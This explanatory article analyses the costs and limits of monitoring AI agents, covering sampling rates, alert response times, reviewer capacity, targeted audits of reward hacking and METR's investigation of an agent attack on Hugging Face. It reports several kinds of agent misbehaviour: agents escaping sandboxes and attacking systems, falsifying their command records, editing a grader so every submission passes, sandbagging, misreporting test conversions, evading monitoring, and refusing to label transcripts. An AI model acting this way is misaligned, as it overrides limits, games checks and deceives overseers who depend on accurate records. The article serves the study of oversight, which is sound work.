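In return, the developer gets some protection against a blind spot in the probes, because a harmful action they miss still has a one in twenty chance of reaching Layer 1. If an agent misbehaves in 20 separate stretches of activity and the system samples each independently, the chance that at least one reaches Layer 1 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

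Anthropic sampled some of its internal traffic at a much lower rate than OpenAI. Diario TI's comparison of the companies, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes a system that reviews transcripts after the fact, using monitors that are weaker models than the ones they watch. Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use takes place where those monitors run, but gives no percentages. It reviewed some of the remaining traffic at a rate of 0.2%. The incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, occurred in that traffic. The 0.2% sample costs a twenty-fifth as much as OpenAI's, but the chance of it including at least one of 20 bad stretches is only about 4%.

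OpenAI skips the probes and starts at Layer 1 when it monitors reinforcement learning for its most advanced models and its own staff's use of its coding agent, Codex. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Skipping them makes financial sense if they would flag most of this work, because a cheap check saves little when it passes nearly everything on. But OpenAI then pays for a language model to read some of its riskiest activity in full, which is probably one reason its overhead is so far above 1%.

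Even there, the reviewer checks only at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. More frequent checks would shorten T in the formula and raise the computing bill.

OpenAI runs these checks asynchronously in training, partly to save time and partly to avoid teaching a model to hide its intentions. When a monitor flags something, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. The drawback is that a model that cheated successfully still gets its reward, and staff have to find and fix whatever made the cheating possible.

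### How quickly people respond

OpenAI ran its October monitors on a replay of the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after that point, so OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

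In a live case in September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The table above uses this 18-minute total, although the agent may keep running after the review begins.

Both results come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. OpenAI strengthened the system after studying the incident, so the system should catch that incident in a replay, which is weak evidence about how it would handle other incidents. The September case is better evidence because it was new, but a single success can't show how many similar cases the monitors missed. OpenAI gives no detection rates in its October account, but it reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more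 than monitors built on two other versions of GPT-5.6, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitors' instructions for Sol.

Measuring what the monitors miss is expensive too. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may overlook misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. By a standard statistical rule, a developer that examines n independent sessions and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one session in 10,000 goes wrong, it must therefore examine about 30,000 sessions with a check that would detect a failure, and find none.

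The 15-minute alerts also depend on someone being at work. OpenAI doesn't page staff around the clock for every alert because false alarms are too common. According to Diario TI, only alerts from training the most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people during business hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex.

This matters for the replay because the Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation. An alert raised at six on a Friday evening and left until nine on Monday morning would wait 63 hours, about twice as long as the warning that OpenAI's monitors would have given. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody has dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. That would avoid waking people but could leave processors idle, since a false alarm on Friday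 evening could stop a run for the whole weekend.

Slow review can delay a response by months. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and that the company discovered it 72 days later, on September 28.

### Watching customers' agents

OpenAI runs an adapted version of its monitoring system on some use of its most capable models outside the company. Unlike the internal system, this version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI adapted the system to account for technical limitations and privacy requirements. For example, some customers have an agreement that OpenAI will retain none of their data, so a monitor may have less of the agent's history to examine.

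Where the technology allows it, the monitor can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, which protects confidential work and moves the cost of human review from OpenAI to the customer. This works well for a hospital whose agent has misunderstood an instruction, because the hospital wants to know and has staff who can respond. It offers little protection when the customer is causing the harm or is a small firm with no security team.

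### Keeping the records

Layers 2 and 3 depend on saved records, and the text costs very little to store. If each action in the invented service leaves 100 kilobytes of text, a million actions a day produce about 36.5 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a full year's records costs $730 a month.

Storing activations costs far more than storing text. A token of English text takes up about four bytes. If one layer of a model produces 8,000 numbers for that token, at two bytes each, storing them takes 16,000 bytes, or 4,000 times as much. Keeping a single layer's activations for the same year of work would cost about $2.9 million a month. Developers therefore run probes while the model is working and discard the activations. To try a new probe on old traffic, they have to run the model over the stored text and pay again for much of the computing.

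Network and system logs are harder to use than to store, because a monitor has to match them with a particular agent's actions. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI was still improving its ability to collect and monitor its security logs in August. Records may also contain passwords and customers' private data, so a company that keeps them has to protect them. A company that has promised not to keep records cannot investigate an agent's actions afterwards.

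### Paying for a model that is easier to monitor

A developer can also spend money on making the agent easier to monitor, instead of on the monitor itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I'll skip the tests" in its chain of thought is more monitorable than one that skips them without comment.

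OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax.

The computing a model uses is roughly proportional to its size times the number of tokens it writes. In an invented example, a large model that uses 100 units per token and writes 1,000 tokens needs 100,000 units. A smaller model that uses 40 units per token but needs 4,000 tokens to do equally well uses 160,000, so the tax is 60%. The monitor also has four times as much reasoning to read. If the monitor uses 10 units for each token it reads, the total for agent and monitor rises from 110,000 units to 200,000, an increase of 82%. The user also waits longer for the answer unless the smaller model writes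 at least four times as fast.

Paying for longer reasoning improves safety only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI reports that Astra and other advanced models have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor by making a bad action sound justified. Diario TI reports figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5. A monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Withholding the reasoning also made monitoring cheaper in that case, because the monitor had less to read.

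In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. Developers will therefore probably have to spend more to get the same protection.

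## What can a small team of reviewers catch?

A monitor can read far more than people can, but a person usually has to decide what an alarm means, and companies employ few people to do it. Reviewers of Anthropic's internal coding agents get through roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). What such a team catches depends on how many false alarms it has to read and how it chooses its cases.

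### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose only 10 of the invented service's million daily actions are harmful, rather than the 100 assumed so far. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless actions, which is about 1,000. Precision is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%, so reviewers read about 111 false alarms for each harmful action flagged.

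If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same monitor gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Share of actions that are harmful | True alarms per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 18,000 | 980 | 94.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
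| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Better recall hardly helps in the last row. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would still have a precision of only 1%. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

If a reviewer could settle each alarm in a minute, reviewing the 1,009 daily alarms would cost about $500 a day, which the company could easily afford. But checking an alarm about an agent's work often means reading back through hours of activity. At half an hour per alarm, the reviews would take 63 people and cost $15,000 a day. A team that could review only thirty alarms a week, picked at random from roughly 7,000, would find a real one about once a month.

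Tests of monitors tend to hide this problem because they contain so many harmful cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 3,010 samples that pair misbehaviour with harmless behaviour. If half the samples are harmless, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,350 true alarms and 15 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. The same monitor would raise 10,000 false alarms a day in the invented service.

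A test of that size also can't measure false-alarm rates as low as a large service needs. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a monitor that raised no false alarms on 1,505 harmless samples could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which would mean 2,000 false alarms a day. Yang and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately, which is more useful than a single accuracy score because neither rate depends on the mix of harmful and harmless samples. Most of the monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that missed less also raised more false alarms.

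Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough that false alarms don't outnumber real ones. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. At a base rate of 2%, nearly all of the example monitor's alarms would be real, so reviewers would waste time mainly on alarms about disasters, which are much rarer.

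### How well AI auditors do

The example monitor is also better than those researchers have tested on long agent transcripts. METR (2025) published 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, and had people label some of them for misbehaviour. The best monitors it tried caught 80–90% of the real cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with newer models as auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding how capable it is). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives figures of about 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging.

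The reward hacking was sometimes blatant. OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest, found that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor flagged this. The sandbagging results are weaker evidence because researchers typically staged the cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then cutting those instructions out of its recorded reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a reworded prompt would have gotten them to do it.

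A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for the invented service, because it would produce 50,000 false alarms a day, or about 5,000 for every harmful action caught. OpenTools gives a much lower ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that also assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and 98% recall, about 3% of the records would have to contain misbehaviour. A company could choose a stricter threshold than 5%, but Hall and Thompson found the same trade-off as Yang and colleagues. They concluded that the auditors they tested could not feasibly catch nearly every case, but were extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

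It may seem odd that an auditor whose alarms are mostly false can give a good estimate, but the false alarms are predictable in bulk. If the auditor flags a share q of all records, the base rate is

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

If an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 6.86% of records, then 2% of the records are harmful. This estimate doesn't require checking which alarms were real, but it is unreliable for very rare harms. If one record in 100,000 is harmful and the company's figure for the false-alarm rate is wrong by a hundredth of a percentage point, the estimate can be more than ten times too high. METR expected about 6% of the labels in one part of its dataset to be wrong, so those transcripts could not establish the false-alarm rate that precisely.

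### Checking at random

A team could also ignore the monitor and check actions at random. If it reviews a share s of all actions, each harmful action has a chance of 1 − s of escaping review. The chance that k of them all escape, if the team picks each action independently, is (1 − s)^k. The chance of reviewing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

Random checks work well for discovering repeated behavior but very poorly for stopping a single disaster. When the invented service reviews 1% of its actions, at $5,000 a day, it has a 1% chance of seeing a single database deletion by an agent. If agents repeat the same forbidden act 100 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%, and for 300 repeats it is 95%. On average, the team first sees the act on its hundredth occurrence.

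The formula assumes that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action will recognise it. If the reviewers were no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the 63% chance would fall to 13%. The formula also assumes that the 100 acts are spread out. If they all happen in one session and the team samples whole sessions, the chance is back to 1%. Sampling single actions avoids this, but the reviewer then lacks the context that might show an action to be harmful.

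Random checks might also deter misbehaviour if agents respond to the risk of being caught. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent they consider. In the simplest case, an agent that gains g from a violation and loses P when caught has no reason to try it if s × P is greater than g, where s is the share of actions audited. If 1% of actions are audited, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain.

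Gans and Holden's result requires that the evidence survive any attempt to hide it, that the agent not know in advance which actions the auditors will pick, and that the developer be able to build a large enough penalty into the agent's objective. More auditing also gives the agents that still misbehave a stronger reason to hide the evidence, so a company that finds fewer violations may be failing to detect them. These findings are theoretical, and nobody has shown that deployed agents weigh penalties in this way.

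### Checking the most suspicious cases first

Ranking transcripts by score usually makes much better use of the same reviewing time. Many monitors can give a score as well as a yes or no, so reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. For example, *RH-Detect* (2026), a test of how well models detect reward hacking, has them give a probability from 0 to 100 that the user would want the transcript flagged.

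A team that can review a 1% random sample, or 10,000 actions a day, could instead review all 1,009 of the example monitor's alarms and have 8,991 reviews left over. If one minute were enough for each alarm, the team would see nine of the ten harmful actions every day, compared with one every ten days under random sampling. It could use the remaining reviews on a random sample of the actions the monitor had not flagged, but it would find one of the monitor's misses only about every 111 days.

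Ranking does badly when no single record looks suspicious. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point out that an auditor can see some failures only by comparing several records, as when someone spreads a misuse campaign over many of them. Each record would get a low score and stay at the bottom of the list. Reviewers could give an AI auditor all the records at once, but Stein and colleagues report that the straightforward way of doing this does not scale to large collections.

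### Spending most where the damage could be greatest

A company can also rank actions by how much harm they could do, and save its most expensive checks for the top of that list. The extra cost across the whole service is

overall overhead = share of actions checked × cost of the check relative to the action

A check that uses 100 times as much computing as the action itself would be impractical to run on every action, but running it on one action in a thousand adds only 10% to the total computing. The invented service could have two people each spend half an hour on each of its 1,000 most dangerous actions for $30,000 a day, which is 6% of what a one-minute review of every action would cost. This weakens the argument that competition will always drive out an expensive safety measure, since a company that applies one to a thousandth of its work can still sell the rest at close to its rivals'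 prices.

Reviewers can catch a dangerous action only if someone has first recognised that kind of action as dangerous. If the company's list covers 80% of the actions that could cause a disaster, even perfect reviewers will miss the other 20%. Still, possible damage is often easier to recognise than bad intent, because it depends on what an agent can reach. A rule can pick out every command that touches the payment system, whatever the agent's reason for running it. The company can also shorten the list by giving very few agents access to that system, just as it would not give every employee access to the bank account.

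The Hugging Face incident is a difficult case for this approach. The agents set up their main message board in the storage of an internal tool for downloading software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they needed only the minimal permissions for installing a package. Few companies would have listed the use of those permissions among their most dangerous actions. About 700 of the agents that met on the board later took part in the attack.

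### Auditing where cheating pays

Choosing what to check also matters in training, where a model can learn to cheat on the cheap test that determines its reward. A stronger test would catch the cheating but may cost too much to run on every attempt. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which attempts should get the stronger test.

Li and colleagues used a common training method called GRPO, in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and learns from how each scores relative to the others. Their main experiment gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, 16 attempts at each programming problem. The model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader would run. The stronger test was the problem's real set of tests. They started from a version of the model that already cheated in about a quarter of its attempts and trained it for 40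 more steps.

Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, a successful cheat earns most when few other attempts pass. If k of the K attempts in a group pass the cheap test and the rest get the same failing score, the boost to each passing attempt is

√((K − 1) × (K − k) / (K × k))

If only one attempt in a group of 16 passes, it gets a boost of 3.75. If eight pass, each gets 0.97, and if fifteen pass, each gets 0.25. An undetected cheat is therefore reinforced 15 times as strongly when it is the only attempt to pass as when it is one of fifteen. Li and colleagues ran the stronger test on whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked about a third of all passing attempts.

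They also changed the penalty for cheating. A pass earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a cheat that they caught −2.5. If caught cheats had scored 0.5 instead, then in a group where every pass was a caught cheat, all sixteen attempts would have had the same score and the model would have learned nothing from that group.

They compared this with random audits that used the same penalty and also checked a third of the passing attempts. Each range covers three runs:

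| What the stronger test checked | Attempts that cheated in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Single attempts at random | 46–56% |
| Nothing | 53% |

The targeted audits also needed about half as many checks as either kind of random audit, because the budget was a share of the passing attempts and fewer attempts passed once the model stopped cheating. In the first five steps, 55–63% of the targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44–46% for groups in random order. This difference is modest compared with the difference in results, which fits the idea that the targeted checks were catching the cheats that mattered most.

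Targeted audits also needed a harsher penalty and a large enough sample. When a caught cheat received only the ordinary failing score, auditing the groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%, no better than auditing groups at random. With the harsher penalty, auditing 10% of passing attempts left cheating above 40% in both runs, while auditing 20% stopped it. A company that audited slightly too few attempts could therefore lose nearly all of the benefit.

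Random audits could also work if each audited group were given more weight, to make up for the groups nobody checked. In a second experiment, on arithmetic puzzles, this method reduced cheating to about 2% or less. But the finished model's accuracy on new problems was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than that of the model trained with targeted audits. Targeted audits gave about the same accuracy as checking every passing attempt, with 28% as many checks.

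These results come from small models and short training runs. The stronger check was a program that Li and colleagues could run on everything and treated as reliable. If the check were instead a tired person who missed some of the cheats, training would push the model towards the kinds of cheating that the person overlooks. They did not test how well their method would work in that case.

### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

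OpenAI gave two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days in its offices to review the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long.

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, reading them all once would have taken one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. METR called a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time it had. METR used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records and pick out passages for people to read. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million over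 the three visits.

METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, excluding wages. At the same price, investigating each of the invented service's 1,009 daily alarms would cost about $310,000 a day, though most of those records would be far shorter.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way help show how the attack worked but reveal little about what the other agents were doing. After METR pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI sent 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents whose records mentioned the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's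 activity. A sample of 100 was large enough to estimate that share, but it could not have found every important message.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an uncomfortable choice of investigator because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident in its own ability to spot them. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a company's models can fairly audit one another.

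The errors METR found were more ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was.

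Checking this work by hand was hard because the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

The records were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that some agents had altered their records more successfully.

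METR's report covers what the agents did over about a week, but not OpenAI's planned fixes. A full investigation would also examine which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

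## How do cost-benefit analyses weigh expensive safety measures?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of computing. That was cheap if it helps prevent a worse incident, and a waste if OpenAI would have fixed the same faults anyway. A cost-benefit analysis tries to settle questions like this by comparing the cost of a measure with the harm it prevents. A measure pays if

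fall in the probability of harm × size of the loss > cost of the measure

Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on monitoring to prevent an accident that would cause a $10 billion loss. The monitoring pays if it lowers the yearly probability of the accident by more than 2 percentage points, because 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the break-even reduction is 0.02 percentage points.

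### Whose loss, and compared with what?

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion. If monitoring costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of the accident by 0.5 percentage points, it prevents an average of $5 billion of damage a year, 25 times its cost. But it saves the developer an average of only $50 million a year, leaving it $150 million a year worse off. The developer and a regulator could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the monitoring is worth buying.

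The answer also depends on the alternative. Suppose the developer could instead buy a cascade. With a possible loss of $10 billion, its choices might look like this:

| Option | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the accident | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | 3% | $300 million | $300 million |
| Cascade | $20 million | 1% | $100 million | $120 million |
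| Full monitoring | $200 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $250 million |

An expensive safety measure is best compared with the next cheaper one. Full monitoring costs $200 million and prevents $250 million of expected loss, so it looks worthwhile compared with no monitoring. But the cascade prevents $200 million of that loss for $20 million, so moving from the cascade to full monitoring costs another $180 million and prevents only another $50 million of expected loss. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, reducing its probability by that last half a percentage point would be worth $5 billion a year, and full monitoring would be the best choice.

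### When nobody knows the probability

The 3% in the table is invented, and nobody has a much better way to estimate the probability of a real AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes and no accepted theory for calculating their probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which takes the danger seriously, also acknowledges that people struggle to estimate the probability of rare or unprecedented events.

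One way to handle an uncertain risk is to calculate how much a safety measure would have to lower it to break even. Lowering the yearly probability of an accident by 2 percentage points prevents one accident every 50 years on average, while lowering it by 0.02 points prevents one every 5,000 years. Someone unsure whether the yearly risk of a $1 trillion accident is 0.1% or 5% might still be confident that monitoring would lower it by 0.02 points. This approach doesn't work when reasonable people disagree about whether the risk is above or below the break-even point, since monitoring can't lower a 1% risk by 2 points.

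The effect of the measure is usually uncertain too. Developers report how many test attacks a monitor catches, but rarely how much it lowers the chance of a disaster. They can at least use the test results to estimate its effect. For example, the asynchronous monitor described earlier, with its 18-minute response, prevents about 63% of a harm that takes an hour to unfold. If it cost $200 million a year, which is 2% of a $10 billion loss, it would break even if the yearly probability of that loss was 2% ÷ 0.63, or about 3.2%. The company would still have to guess whether the risk is that high, but it would not have to guess the monitor's effect, provided real incidents resemble the tests.

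### The missing bargee

Courts make a similar comparison after an accident, when they decide whether someone was negligent. The best-known formula for this comparison comes from a dispute over whether a company should have paid someone to keep watch.

In January 1944, a barge carrying flour, the Anna C, broke loose from a pier in New York. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody realised it was leaking. The bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank, and its owner sued the companies responsible for the tug whose crew had failed to moor it securely.

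In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips the precautions is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the danger varies with time and place, rising when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. He also counted the burden on the bargee, who "must go ashore at times". Since wartime crews were constantly moving barges during the short January days, he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

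Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, even if the precaution would prevent only part of it. For example, a bargee could have saved the Anna C from sinking, but Hand accepted that the tug's crew would have ignored a bargee's protests about the mooring lines. In one of the earlier cases that Hand reviewed, a barge broke loose while its bargee was asleep on board. The owner had paid for the precaution and got nothing from it, as a company does when a tired reviewer approves everything. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. The modern version usually compares the cost of each extra precaution with the extra harm it would prevent, as in the choice between a cascade and full monitoring.

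L includes injuries to other people, so a company that expects to face this test in court has a reason to count losses it could otherwise ignore. That reason is weaker if victims can't trace the harm to the company or if the damages would bankrupt it.

### Grossly disproportionate costs

British safety law goes further and requires some measures that cost more than the harm they prevent. Employers must often keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that an owner can reject a precaution as too expensive only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

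The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its guidance for inspectors on the *Edwards* case. The magazine SHP points out in *Legislation and proportionality* that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim that predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now applies the test.

*HSE's Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year. The plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, eliminating the risk would be worth:

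| Harm | Number of people | Value per person | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, £9,283 would be the most the company should spend. HSE multiplies this figure by a disproportion factor, which in this example is unlikely to be more than 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. There is no official formula for the factor. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

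No AI developer has to use these factors for its models, but they would change the earlier example a great deal. To justify $200 million a year of monitoring, the yearly probability would have to fall by at least this many percentage points:

| Loss | Ordinary test | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.002 |

Unlike an economist, HSE also measures each option against the present situation and expects the company to choose the safest one whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. A developer with no monitoring and a possible loss of $10 billion would have to buy the full version, even though the cascade is much cheaper, because the full version costs $200 million and prevents $250 million of harm. If the developer already had the cascade, upgrading would cost $180 million and prevent $50 million of harm, a ratio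 of 3.6. It would have to upgrade if the factor was 10 but not if it was 3. A company that already has a cheap measure may therefore be required to do less than one that has nothing.

Several other HSE rules limit when a company can reject a safety measure because of its cost. The company can't argue that it is unable to afford the measure. It can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. If a measure is too expensive to use everywhere, the company still has to consider using it where the risk is especially high or the cost especially low. For AI agents, that would mean checking the most dangerous actions even when checking every action is too expensive.

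Because the numbers can be unreliable, HSE also expects a company to vary its assumptions and see whether the answer changes. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three or more, a company that finds a measure just over the limit hasn't made a convincing case against it, unless it has already used the most cautious figure.

### Putting a price on a life

HSE's £1,336,800 is what economists call a value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. The economics newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. US government agencies use a figure of about $10 million or more when they assess safety rules.

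Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, which works out to $1.2 million per life saved. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $50 billion a year, so airbags easily pass a cost-benefit test. At the same value per life, the $10 billion accident in the earlier example is equivalent to 1,000 deaths and the $1 trillion accident to 100,000.

### Jones's estimate for the whole economy

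*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies cost-benefit analysis to the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). He also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

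In his model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, everyone either dies or lives on. Spending more lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to consume now. The best choice is the point where another dollar spent on safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this happens when

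s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the remaining risk of extinction, v is the value of people's remaining lives measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a rough first answer, Jones uses low values of 1% for δ, 180 for v and 0.01 for η. Multiplying them implies that society should spend about 1.8% of GDP a year.

The full model also has to specify how spending affects the risk. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% with no spending and that money can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would halve the removable part. After ten years of spending a share s of GDP, the risk that remains is

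0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the US, with GDP per person of $85,000 and about 340 million people, that is about $4.6 trillion a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
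|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk with no spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk with no spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as everyone alive now | 29.5% |

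Better technology can lower the best level of spending, as in the 80% row, because society can then remove most of the risk while spending less.

Every row is above 5%, but Jones shows that society should spend nothing on reducing the risk if the first dollar does less good than a dollar of consumption. This happens if the starting risk is 0.1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as he assumes. To allow for this uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs at zero fell to 13%.

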